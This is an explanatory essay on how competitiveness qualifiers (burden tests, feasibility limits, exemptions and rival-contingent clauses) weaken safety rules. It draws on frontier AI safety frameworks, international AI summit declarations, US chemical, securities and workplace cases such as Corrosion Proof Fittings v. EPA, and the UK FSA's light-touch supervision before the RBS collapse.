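# How competitiveness clauses in AI safety rules affect what is enforced

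## What a competitiveness qualifier is and where it sits in a safety rule

A safety rule requires or forbids an action to protect other people from harm. Lawmakers often add wording that limits the rule for the sake of industry. It may require regulators to pick the least burdensome option, forbid them to hold up innovation, or bind companies to a duty only while their rivals are bound too. Such wording is a competitiveness qualifier, and the part of the rule it limits is the safety duty. Qualifiers are familiar from the regulation of chemicals, workplaces and finance. They now also appear in laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI), particularly those for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. Some AI companies have also written qualifiers into their own safety policies.

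A qualifier is part of a rule's text, so someone can invoke it before an inspector or a judge years after the rule is published. A cost-benefit analysis done before the rule is written works differently. Officials count whatever costs they can find, including costs to the public, and settle on a requirement. Companies must then comply even if the analysis no longer holds. The distinction blurs when a statute says a rule fails unless its benefits justify its costs, because the analysis then becomes a burden test, which is a qualifier.

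Lobbying can weaken a rule without adding a qualifier to it. Suppose a company persuades legislators to double the computing-power threshold for required testing. The company's model now falls below the threshold, and nothing in the statute shows why. This may reduce safety more than any qualifier would have, but nobody can cite the change in a dispute, and the company doesn't have to prove anything to benefit. Outsiders can at least read a qualifier and follow what happens when someone relies on it.

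### One duty, seven qualifiers

An invented duty without a qualifier might read, "A developer shall test each frontier AI model for bioweapon assistance before release." Bioweapon assistance here means help that would let a person make or use a biological weapon. Compliance with this duty depends only on whether the developer ran the test. The table adds each type of qualifier to the same duty, also in invented wording.

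| Type | The duty with the qualifier added | Who can invoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | "This Act aims to prevent catastrophic misuse while supporting innovation. A developer shall test each frontier AI model for bioweapon assistance before release." | Anyone arguing over an unclear word, such as "release"; it is rarely enough on its own |
| Burden test | "The agency may require this test only if it shows that the benefits justify the costs and that no less burdensome measure would do." | A developer or trade association that challenges the requirement |
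| Feasibility limit | "A developer shall run this test as thoroughly as the industry can technically and economically bear." | Developers who say the test costs too much, and campaigners who say the industry could bear more |
| Secondary objective | "The agency shall enforce the testing duty and, so far as that duty allows, promote the growth of the AI industry." | The agency itself, and the ministers and legislators who oversee it |
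| Exemption for exposed firms | "A developer shall run this test unless it competes mainly with foreign developers that have no such duty." | Any developer that meets the condition |
| Postponement | "A developer shall run this test from 2030." | The legislature, which sets or moves the date; developers benefit without lifting a finger |
| Rival-contingent clause | "A developer shall run this test unless a competitor has released a comparable model without it." | The developer, on its own finding about the competitor |

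Under a burden test, the agency has to prove its case, which is hard to do for AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from historical rates of component failure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, explains in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative and rely on expert judgement. An agency has little data for putting a value on preventing a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out. In 1991, a US appeals court threw out most of a federal ban on asbestos under wording of this type, despite decades of medical evidence against asbestos.

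Under a feasibility limit, the agency does not have to weigh a test's costs against its benefits. It has to show that companies can carry out the test and pay for it, and an expensive test can be upheld even if its benefit is uncertain. To use an exemption or a postponement, a developer only has to show that its model fits the category or that the date has not arrived, whether or not the model is safe. A rival-contingent clause differs from the others because the duty is switched off by facts about another company, and that company holds most of the evidence.

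### Frontier safety frameworks

The best-known AI clauses that depend on what rivals do are in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. Safeguards reduce a model's risk. Examples are misuse filters, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a delayed release. The research organisation METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions that year. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one.

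The frameworks work by "if-then" steps. A developer first names a capability that would worry it. In the OpenAI framework that METR examined, one such capability is giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The developer then tests its models for that capability and, if a model has it, judges whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The Frontier Model Forum treats the threshold for the capability as separate from the one for the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI also has a higher capability level, for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

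A clause that depends on what rivals do usually affects the judgement about safeguards, so the same test result can lead to a different response. OpenAI's clause, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, though it must stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

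The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists differences between frameworks in their risk tiers, in how often developers test and in how far their commitments go, with some including deletion of a model's weights and others only a pause in development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Many of the measures are voluntary. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that this may make them easier to adapt but may also be a limitation. California's Senate Bill 53, however, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a qualifier that a company drafts for itself can become part of a legal duty.

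### Where a rule can weaken

A safety duty passes through several groups between the legislature and the company that is supposed to obey it, and each group can weaken the duty.

When drafting a rule, legislators decide whom the duty covers and when it starts. Exemptions and postponements have most of their effect at this stage, because an inspector has nothing to enforce against a model that the statute leaves out.

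When a statute leaves details to an agency, the agency has to decide through rulemaking which bioweapon tests count, who may run them and how long they should take. If a burden test or a feasibility limit applies, agency staff need cost figures, and the companies have most of them. Staff may choose a quick set of written questions over a laboratory trial because they doubt they could defend the trial in court, or they may drop the requirement. Little of this reaches the public record, so a count of lawsuits will understate the effect of a burden test.

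Supervision is the routine work of checking developers, in which the agency decides which ones to inspect, what evidence to accept, and how much extra time to grant. A secondary objective probably matters most at this stage, because it affects many small decisions that no court is likely to review.

In court review, a company asks a judge to strike down the requirement, or a decision made under it, by arguing that it fails a burden test or exceeds a feasibility limit. If the judge suspends the requirement during the case, enforcement is delayed even if the agency wins.

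Penalties are the last part of a safety rule, and a clear duty achieves little if companies profit by breaking it. Suppose that testing would delay a release by a week and cost the developer $50 million in sales, while skipping the test carries a one-in-five chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $2 million, so the developer gains $48 million on average by not testing. A qualifier can appear in the penalty provisions too, for instance as an instruction to consider a company's competitive position when setting the fine.

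In a purely voluntary framework, the same company drafts the policy, interprets it and checks its own compliance, perhaps with help from outside reviewers, and it faces no fine for a breach.

### Qualifiers in international AI texts

Governments have put pro-innovation wording next to their warnings since the first AI safety summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. One paragraph later, they agreed that countries should consider "a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments called for policy frameworks that "foster safe, innovative and inclusive AI ecosystems" in a declaration published by the UK government.

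Sixteen developers agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (copy in the policy archive AGORA), under which each would publish a safety framework. In the extreme, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. That commitment has no exception for what rivals do. The commercial qualifier applies to transparency, where companies may withhold details that would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The companies did keep a good deal of discretion, since they define the thresholds themselves, with outside input, and may change their approach if they explain why in public. But where a signatory's framework makes safeguards depend on rivals, the company added that condition after or apart from Seoul.

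Later texts put more emphasis on growth. In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, said they must "better drive innovation and adoption" of trustworthy AI. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers named cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological capabilities as possible misuses of AI, and in the next sentence spoke of "taking a pro-innovation approach to addressing these risks". The declaration of the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi has the support of 87 countries, again including the United States and China. On security, it recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks "that enable innovation".

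One exception is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president on 21 September, in which 22 leaders and ministers called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" without any condition about innovation or competitiveness. Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Five of those governments had a leader or minister who backed the September call. In the declaration, developers promised to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. This is not strictly a competitiveness qualifier, since proportionality to risk is a reason to test dangerous models more rigorously, but the sentence does not specify who decides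 what is appropriate. The same signatories accepted a firmer duty to build mechanisms for shutting their models down.

Nearly all the pro-innovation language in these declarations is a statement of purpose, the type that is hardest to invoke. No company can go to court over the Bletchley text. If the text has any influence, it comes when officials drafting a national law can point to wording their government has already accepted.

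### The reasons for qualifiers and the main worry

One reason for qualifiers is that developers may move abroad to avoid strict rules. If a country makes testing expensive, developers can train and release their models from somewhere with weaker rules, and the country then loses both the industry and its power to supervise it. The risk depends on what triggers the duty. If a rule applies only to models trained in the country, a developer can escape it by training elsewhere. A rule that covers every model sold in a large market is harder to escape, because it still applies after the developer moves, and leaving the market means losing revenue.

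A related reason is that one developer's safeguards may be wasted if its rivals don't match them. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected model, so the careful developer loses sales while the danger stays roughly the same. The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed standards "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards", and that developers may be unable to keep to them without industry-wide standards. The argument is weaker for risks specific to the developer's own model, such as an accident during training or the theft of its weights, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make those less likely.

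Regulating too early can also do harm. The UK government wrote in a March 2023 white paper that "a heavy-handed and rigid approach can stifle innovation and slow AI adoption", and cited satellite navigation and smartphones as devices that once carried risks and now bring large benefits. Biology is a harder and better example. The knowledge that lets a model speed up drug discovery is close to the knowledge that would help someone build a pathogen, so a crude test could block both. Tests are also still changing, and a statute that fixes one method may lock in a poor one. This is a good argument for rules that an agency can revise, but it is less clear whether it supports a lasting exception for industry.

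The main worry about qualifiers is that they give developers a reason to look for evidence that testing is burdensome. Such evidence is of little use to a developer under a plain duty to test, but it may allow an earlier release if the rule includes a burden test or a rival-contingent clause. The developer also knows its own costs far better than the agency does. Rival-contingent clauses are also dangerous because two developers can each cite the other. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that when developers measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available, many small increases can build up into "risk creep", and one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone.

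Defenders of qualifiers can reply that commercial pressure persists when a legislature leaves the clause out. It may lead to a higher threshold in the statute or an inspection that never happens, and outsiders would find either much harder to spot than a qualifier. This reply is strongest for clauses under which an outside body decides, on published evidence, whether the condition holds, and much weaker where the developer makes that decision about itself.

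## Burden and feasibility tests applied by courts

American courts have interpreted burden tests and feasibility limits since the 1970s, mostly in cases about chemicals, workplaces and air pollution. They have struck down some rules that agencies spent ten years developing and upheld others despite similar complaints about cost.

### The "least burdensome" requirement

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to restrict the tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) notes that these chemicals could stay on sale without any safety testing. Under the Act's policy section, EPA was not to impede technological innovation unduly, although the primary purpose was protection from unreasonable risk. Section 6 contained a stronger qualifier, which required EPA to control an "unreasonable risk" by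 "using the least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. EPA also had to consider the national economy, small business and innovation. A court had to set aside any rule that lacked "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than most federal rules have to meet.

Section 6 listed seven kinds of requirement, beginning with a ban on manufacture and ending with notifying buyers and replacing the product. Between these were bans on particular uses, warning labels, record-keeping and other measures. Judges later treated the list as a ranking, although it was not labeled as one.

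EPA chose asbestos as its test case. It began work in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and in July 1989 banned nearly all asbestos products in three stages ending in 1996. Manufacturers sued over the ban, which EPA estimated would cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 if deaths prevented later counted for less.

In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned most of EPA's asbestos ban. Judge Jerry Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, agreed that EPA could use the Toxic Substances Control Act against a danger that spanned many industries, and he let it keep the ban on new uses and on products no longer made. His main objection to the rest was that EPA had compared banning asbestos only with adding no further regulation. It had not worked out how many lives labels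 or stricter workplace controls would save, or at what cost. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates.

Smith then set out what EPA should have done. Once it has shown that a product is dangerous, it must estimate the costs and benefits of each option in turn, starting with the least burdensome. It may ban the product only if the milder options would leave too much risk. The court inferred the duty to do a calculation for every option, which the phrase "least burdensome" does not mention, by reading the phrase together with the order of the list and the substantial-evidence standard. Under the same wording, an agency that wanted laboratory trials of an AI model would have to show with figures why written questions, user warnings or a reporting duty would each fall short.

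EPA had argued in part that workplace limits would fail because the government would not enforce them properly. In a footnote to the ruling, Smith called this an improper assumption, since the remedy for poor enforcement is better enforcement. A court can therefore reject a strict rule in favor of a milder one that works only on paper, even when the strict rule is easier to enforce.

The court set out EPA's own estimates for each product.

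| Product banned | Lives saved over thirteen years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Smith did not believe Congress would have thought it reasonable to spend $200–300 million to save about seven lives over thirteen years. He added that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen people in the same period.

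The table omits brakes and similar products, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit. EPA expected a ban on them to save more than 102 lives at a comparatively low cost. Across the whole rule, its estimates average roughly $2–5 million per life saved. Smith wrote that the court would have been tempted to uphold the brake ban if the industry had disputed only the figures. But the court struck it down because EPA had not properly examined either the milder options or the chance that brakes without asbestos would cause more road deaths.

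The estimates were also low because EPA treated every life saved after 2000 as an unquantified benefit, even though asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. The court refused to accept such benefits as a "trump card" against large costs.

### The defence of the ruling

In a case note also titled *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1992), Nakayama defended the decision as an example of judges preventing wasteful regulation. Nakayama argued that no toxic substance is completely safe or completely unsafe, so a regulator should compare the benefits of a ban with what society gives up by not using the material. Nakayama added that money and staff are limited, and cited a judge's complaint, from another case, that officials had spent $7.6 million and 150 staff-years to prevent one cancer death every thirteen years.

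The evidence on substitutes supports this view best, because a safety rule can kill people if the regulator overlooks the dangers of the replacements. Builders would have replaced asbestos pipe mainly with PVC or ductile iron. EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might carry an equivalent cancer risk, and in separate proceedings it had estimated that PVC plants could cause as many as twenty deaths a year. The pipe ban would have saved three or four lives in thirteen years. For brakes, EPA had commissioned a study from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, and one of its authors expected extra skidding deaths to outweigh the health benefits of the ban.

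But the court raised the point about substitutes mainly under a separate requirement, that a rule must have a reasonable basis, so the point does not depend on the "least burdensome" phrase. Congress could have required EPA to check the dangers of substitutes without also requiring it to calculate the costs and benefits of every milder option.

### Chemicals restricted before and after the ruling

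EPA had rarely used its power over existing chemicals before 1991. Nakayama's note cites a count of four rules to reduce exposure by 1990, including the asbestos ban. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later counted five chemicals or groups of chemicals that EPA had regulated under this power. One of the five was PCBs, a group once common in electrical equipment, which Congress had singled out in the Act.

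EPA did not reissue the asbestos rule after the 1991 ruling, and according to Rothschild it did not try to ban a chemical under section 6 again between then and 2016. In June 2016 Congress amended the Act and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. By the end of 2024 EPA had restricted ten existing chemicals. Five were long-lasting chemicals that build up in the body, which the amendment had required EPA to act on quickly. The rest were chrysotile asbestos, methylene chloride and three other chlorinated solvents.

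These counts are consistent with the "least burdensome" requirement having stopped EPA, but they do not establish that it did. EPA was already slow before any court had interpreted the phrase, regulating about five chemicals in the law's first fifteen years. It was also slow under other laws. Nakayama's note cites a count of only eight pollutants regulated under the Clean Air Act's section on hazardous emissions, which had no such requirement.

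Rothschild, who went through EPA's archives, entirely rejects the accepted account of why the asbestos ban failed. Rothschild attributes the failure largely to EPA's long dispute with the White House budget office over which agency should deal with asbestos, and to EPA's refusal to quantify all the harm the ban would prevent. EPA had the information to justify the ban on cost-benefit grounds but did not use it. EPA also made procedural mistakes. After the hearings closed, it adopted a new way of estimating exposure that raised the expected benefits by more than a third, so the industry had no chance to test it.

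If Rothschild is right, EPA could have tried again, since the court returned the rule for further work and did not forbid a ban. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the phrase had no effect.

 

With better figures on benefits, EPA would still have lacked an analysis of each milder option for each product. Its staff had also just seen ten years of work fail.

The 2016 amendment also changed much more than one phrase. Congress barred EPA from considering costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though EPA still considers them when choosing a restriction. Democrats won this change by accepting wider preemption of state chemical laws, which the industry had long wanted. Congress also set deadlines for evaluating chemicals and writing rules, which alone might account for several of the ten restrictions.

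### The rulings of 2026

On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint stripping, along with the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. The rule had banned 40 of the chemical's 53 uses (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The judges found that EPA's risk assessment lacked substantial evidence and did not use the best available science (Bergeson 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). EPA may not play down information in its own record without a robust justification. The industry won by challenging the science, ten years after the "least burdensome" requirement was removed.

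Two months later the same court dismissed every challenge to EPA's 2024 ban on chrysotile asbestos. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the parties, reported that a government lawyer told the judges at the June hearing that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, ruled that neither the industry groups nor the union and health groups that wanted a stricter rule had properly shown standing, meaning an injury that entitles them to sue. The judges did not address the question the government lawyer raised, so the decision offers little reassurance that another ban would survive a challenge.

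The demand for substantial evidence can also work against an agency that regulates too little. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, 2026) reports that EPA had failed to justify leaving the chemical uncontrolled in wastewater, solid waste and recycled articles. The judges also rejected the agency's argument that wider controls would cost too much.

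An administration that wants weaker rules can get them without a burden test, and other rules from 2024 were weakening without any ruling on the merits. By the end of June 2026, according to Duvall and colleagues, courts had paused the cases on perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride while EPA prepared to amend both rules. *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the changes to the perchloroethylene rule may include its workplace exposure limit. Final rules on three further chemicals were years overdue. Borst (2026) reported in *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* that in July EPA gave industry more time to meet worker-protection requirements for two chemicals.

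### Business Roundtable and the duty to consider competition

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a qualifier with much softer wording. Since 1996 it has had to consider, in addition to investor protection, whether a rule will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". Congress did not require the SEC to choose the cheapest rule or to show that benefits exceed costs. As written, the clause resembles the growth objectives of some British regulators more than a burden test.

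In 2010 the SEC voted three to two to let shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot if they had held at least 3% of the voting power for three years. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued. The SEC suspended the rule before it took effect, and in July 2011 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck it down.

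In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), Judge Douglas Ginsburg found fault with almost every step of the economic analysis by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Chamber had submitted figures showing that contested board elections cost large companies $4–14 million. The SEC replied, without evidence, that directors might decide not to fight. To show that the rule would improve companies' performance, it relied on two studies, one of which it admitted was hard to interpret. It set aside contrary work, including a study in which companies with dissident directors did 19–40% worse than their peers over two years. Its estimate of the benefits also assumed that shareholders would use the rule often, while its estimate of the costs assumed they would seldom use it.

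Courts should reject that last inconsistency under any statute. The court's demand for numbers is more troubling for a safety regulator. Ginsburg faulted the SEC for not choosing between rival cost estimates or at least offering a rough estimate of its own. A duty to quantify tends to favour the side that can document its costs, because it is hard to put a monetary value on harms that have not happened yet.

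The clause itself may not have caused the defeat. Ahdieh, in *Re-Analyzing Cost-Benefit Analysis*, observes that courts had shown little inclination to question the SEC's assessments until a run of cases that ended with this one. *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis* traces the judges' demand for economic findings to cases older than the statutory wording. The same court was also more lenient in 2014, when it accepted that the SEC could not quantify the humanitarian benefits of a rule on minerals from Congo's war zones, though it struck down part of that rule on free-speech grounds. It probably helped that Congress had ordered the SEC to write the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the D.C. Circuit rejected another Chamber of Commerce challenge in 2026, this time to EPA's cost-benefit analysis for a rule under the Superfund law on contaminated sites. Legislators who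 write "consider" into a statute cannot know how much proof judges will require.

### Feasibility in workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set limits on toxic substances that protect every worker from serious damage to health, "to the extent feasible". Courts have mostly declined to read those words as a broad protection for employers.

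In *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), unions challenged OSHA's asbestos standard, which allowed five fibres per cubic centimetre at first and two from July 1976. They argued that OSHA should have ignored employers' costs. The D.C. Circuit held that OSHA could take costs into account, because Congress had not meant to protect workers by putting their employers out of business. But the court said a standard could be feasible even if it was expensive and cut into profits, and even if it bankrupted a company that had lagged behind the rest of its industry in protecting workers.

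The judges also said OSHA could properly consider whether a standard would leave an industry unable to compete with imports or substitute products. That made competition a factor for the agency to weigh but gave no employer a right to an exemption. The court then sent part of the rule back in the unions' favour because OSHA had delayed the two-fibre limit for all industries without explaining why those that could comply sooner should have the extra time.

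*United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980) made the test more precise. OSHA had cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. The D.C. Circuit required OSHA to show a reasonable possibility that the typical company could meet the limit in most of its operations. OSHA also had to estimate the costs and show that they were unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even if some marginal companies failed. OSHA could require technology that companies had not yet developed. The court upheld the standard for major lead users such as smelters and battery makers, but required OSHA to do more work on feasibility for many other industries.

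A year later, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, the cotton industry asked the Supreme Court to turn the feasibility limit into a burden test. OSHA had limited cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, at an estimated cost of about $656 million, and the companies wanted the agency to show that the benefits justified the cost. The Court refused. It held that "feasible" meant capable of being done, and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except whether the protection was achievable. The Court accepted OSHA's finding that the industry would remain profitable and competitive, although some marginal employers might close. Ten years later, Smith cited the decision to contrast it with the asbestos case, because the Supreme Court had remarked that statutes on "unreasonable risk" do call for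 some balancing of costs and benefits.

OSHA's record on asbestos gives some idea of the practical difference. In 1971 it allowed twelve fibres per cubic centimetre, and by the time of the 1991 ruling it had cut the limit to 0.2. Those limits protected people only at work, and only if employers obeyed them. An agency that sets limits by feasibility can also be slow. Nakayama's note cites an estimate that fewer than a quarter of identified workplace carcinogens were regulated in the early 1990s. OSHA also has to prove that a danger is significant before it considers feasibility, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down its benzene limit because it had not done so.

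A more basic weakness of feasibility limits is that they cannot require more than the industry can survive. Even if no achievable level of lead in the air were safe, OSHA could not set a limit that closed the lead industry, whereas EPA could at least try to justify a ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act. This matters for frontier AI models if some capability turns out to have no adequate safeguard, because even the strictest rule the industry could survive might then be too weak.

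### Whitman and statutes without a cost clause

Congress told EPA, in the Clean Air Act's provisions on national air quality, to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety, and did not mention costs. When EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997, industry groups argued that it should have considered the cost. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it would not have granted so important a power through vague words about safety margins.

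States do consider costs later, when they choose which polluters must cut emissions and how. Industry can therefore use cost to contest how the limit is met, but not the limit itself. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit left tighter soot limits in place even though Republican states, business groups and the Trump administration wanted them removed, as reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*.

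Courts may require an agency to consider costs even when a statute doesn't mention them. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court faulted the agency for ignoring costs when it decided that regulating mercury from power plants was "appropriate and necessary". The majority reasoned that a word as broad as "appropriate" naturally includes cost. Legislators who want a duty without a burden test need to tie it to a standard such as public health.

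### Wording, proof and the laggard firm

| Statute | Key wording | What the agency must show | Whose costs can defeat the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976–2016 | "least burdensome requirements" | Milder options would leave too much risk | Those of each banned product's makers and users |
| Securities laws, since 1996 | "efficiency, competition, and capital formation" | It has assessed the economic effects on good evidence | Those of any group whose costs it neglected |
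| Occupational Safety and Health Act | "to the extent feasible" | The typical company can comply and the industry will survive | Those of the industry as a whole |
| Clean Air Act, national limits | "requisite to protect the public health" | Health requires the limit | Nobody's |

In all four, the agency has to supply evidence for its rule. That evidence is much harder to find under a "least burdensome" requirement, because the agency must predict the results of milder rules that nobody has tried. To show feasibility, it can inspect the best-run factories and read the industry's accounts. Once a workplace standard is in force, the burden of proof can shift to the employer. OSHA has to show only that the typical company can comply, and an employer that claims to be an exception must prove it.

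A test based on the whole industry also reduces what companies gain by delaying safety improvements. The employer that has spent least on safety faces the highest cost of catching up, but under *Hodgson* that cost is no defence. Each company that installs better equipment makes it easier for OSHA to show that the others could do the same. Under the burden test in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, by contrast, the strongest objections came from the makers of products with no good substitute, and they had little reason to help find one.

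An industry-wide test may work less well for frontier AI, which has only a few leading developers. If two of them can afford a demanding safety test and three cannot, it is hard to say what the typical company can do. The *Hodgson* court said that a delay might be justified where only a few leading companies could comply quickly, since the standard might otherwise concentrate the industry among them. In an industry of five companies, the slower ones could make that argument against nearly any strict requirement.

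## Regulators told to protect competitiveness as well as safety

A secondary objective can weaken supervision without leaving a public explanation, whereas a judge who strikes down a rule under a burden test has to give one. Suppose a legislature sets up an AI safety agency with forty inspectors and tells it to support the growth of the AI industry as far as safety allows. The agency has to report each year on how quickly it approves new models. Because ministers can see delays in approvals, its managers move six inspectors to that work, and the other thirty-four visit each developer less often. The agency can do this without breaking the law and without any company having to prove that inspections cost too much.

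British financial regulation is a good place to study how a competitiveness duty affects enforcement, because Parliament gave regulators one in 2000, removed it in 2012 and brought it back in a different form in 2023.

### The 2000 Act and "light-touch" supervision

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated banks, insurers and brokers, had objectives under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 such as protecting consumers and maintaining confidence in the market. In pursuing them, it also had to "have regard" to other matters, including the desirability of maintaining the UK's competitive position. This instruction was weak, since the FSA had to consider competitiveness but did not have to achieve anything for the industry.

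Ministers put the FSA under much more pressure than the Act did. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, who ran the Treasury, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch" in inspection. Two days later the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained in a speech that heavy-handed FSA supervision was holding back business. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to reassure Blair, pointing out that the FSA had only six people supervising HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, and that American regulators used many times more staff on banks of that size. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object.

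The letter came to light in the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), an inquiry into RBS, which the government had rescued with £45.5 billion of public money. The FSA's team supervising RBS was about as small as its team for HSBC. From 2006 the FSA offered well-run firms a "regulatory dividend", which could mean fewer risk assessments or lower capital requirements. RBS received it in 2006 and 2007. In 2007 RBS also helped to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, after seeing "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information about it. The purchase played a large part in RBS's failure.

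The FSA's board paid little attention to whether banks were sound. Between January 2006 and July 2007, only one of the 61 major topics it discussed concerned banks' financial soundness, as did only one of the 110 items in the chief executive's reports to the board. Competitiveness was one reason, but the FSA also policed how tens of thousands of firms treated their customers, and a series of mis-selling scandals had taken up much of the board's time.

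After RBS collapsed, the FSA's lawyers investigated and decided they lacked the evidence to bring a case with a reasonable chance of success. One difficulty was that no code or standard defined adequate research before a takeover, and RBS had done about as much as other companies did in contested bids. The FSA had moved from detailed rules towards broad principles, partly to reduce the burden on firms. More detailed rules might have given the lawyers something to enforce, although the FSA did not blame the competitiveness instruction for the lack of a case.

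### Whether the instruction caused the failures

In July 2010 the UK government saw a strong argument for counting "excessive concern for competitiveness" among the causes of regulatory failure. It also thought regulators had understood complex new products poorly because they believed financial innovation deserved unconditional support. The following year the FSA wrote that if its leaders had proposed stricter supervision before the summer of 2007, they would almost certainly have met "extensive complaints" about harm to London's competitiveness.

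Both accounts are plausible, but the government and the FSA each had something to gain from theirs. The government had just replaced the Labour ministers who championed light-touch regulation, and the FSA was explaining its own failure. Neither separated the effect of the Act's wording from the effect of ministers' demands, which Brown and Blair could have made without the Act.

The looser capital rules in force before the crisis are a reason to doubt that the instruction mattered much, because central banks and regulators from many countries had agreed them together, and most of them thought the rules were sophisticated. Capital is the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses. The FSA later estimated that, under the stricter international definition adopted after the crisis, RBS had capital of about 2% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007. The new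 standard called for at least 9.5% in normal times and would have prevented RBS's bid for ABN AMRO.

Banking crises also happened without competitiveness clauses, and having a clause was not enough to cause one. American bank supervisors had no matching duty to protect international competitiveness, and they had far more staff, yet Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in US history. Canadian law required the banking supervisor to have due regard to banks' need to compete effectively, and no Canadian bank failed in the crisis. Ireland is a better example for critics of these clauses, because its central bank had a statutory objective of developing the financial services industry and the country then suffered one of the worst banking collapses anywhere.

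The FSA also became much stricter while the instruction was still law. It had six people supervising RBS in August 2007 and 23 by December 2011, according to City A.M.'s *RBS REPORT*. The crisis had changed what ministers and the public wanted, and the instruction to have regard to competitiveness did not prevent the FSA from nearly quadrupling the team.

The instruction probably made light supervision easier to defend, but it probably wasn't the main reason for it. If it did do damage, the damage was most likely to staffing and to the rules on liquidity (a bank's ability to pay what it owes at short notice). No international standard for liquidity existed, so the FSA could have tightened its own rules without waiting for other countries, but it chose to give liquidity a low priority.

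### The secondary objective since 2023

In 2012 Parliament replaced the FSA with two regulators and dropped the competitiveness instruction. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees markets and how firms treat their customers.

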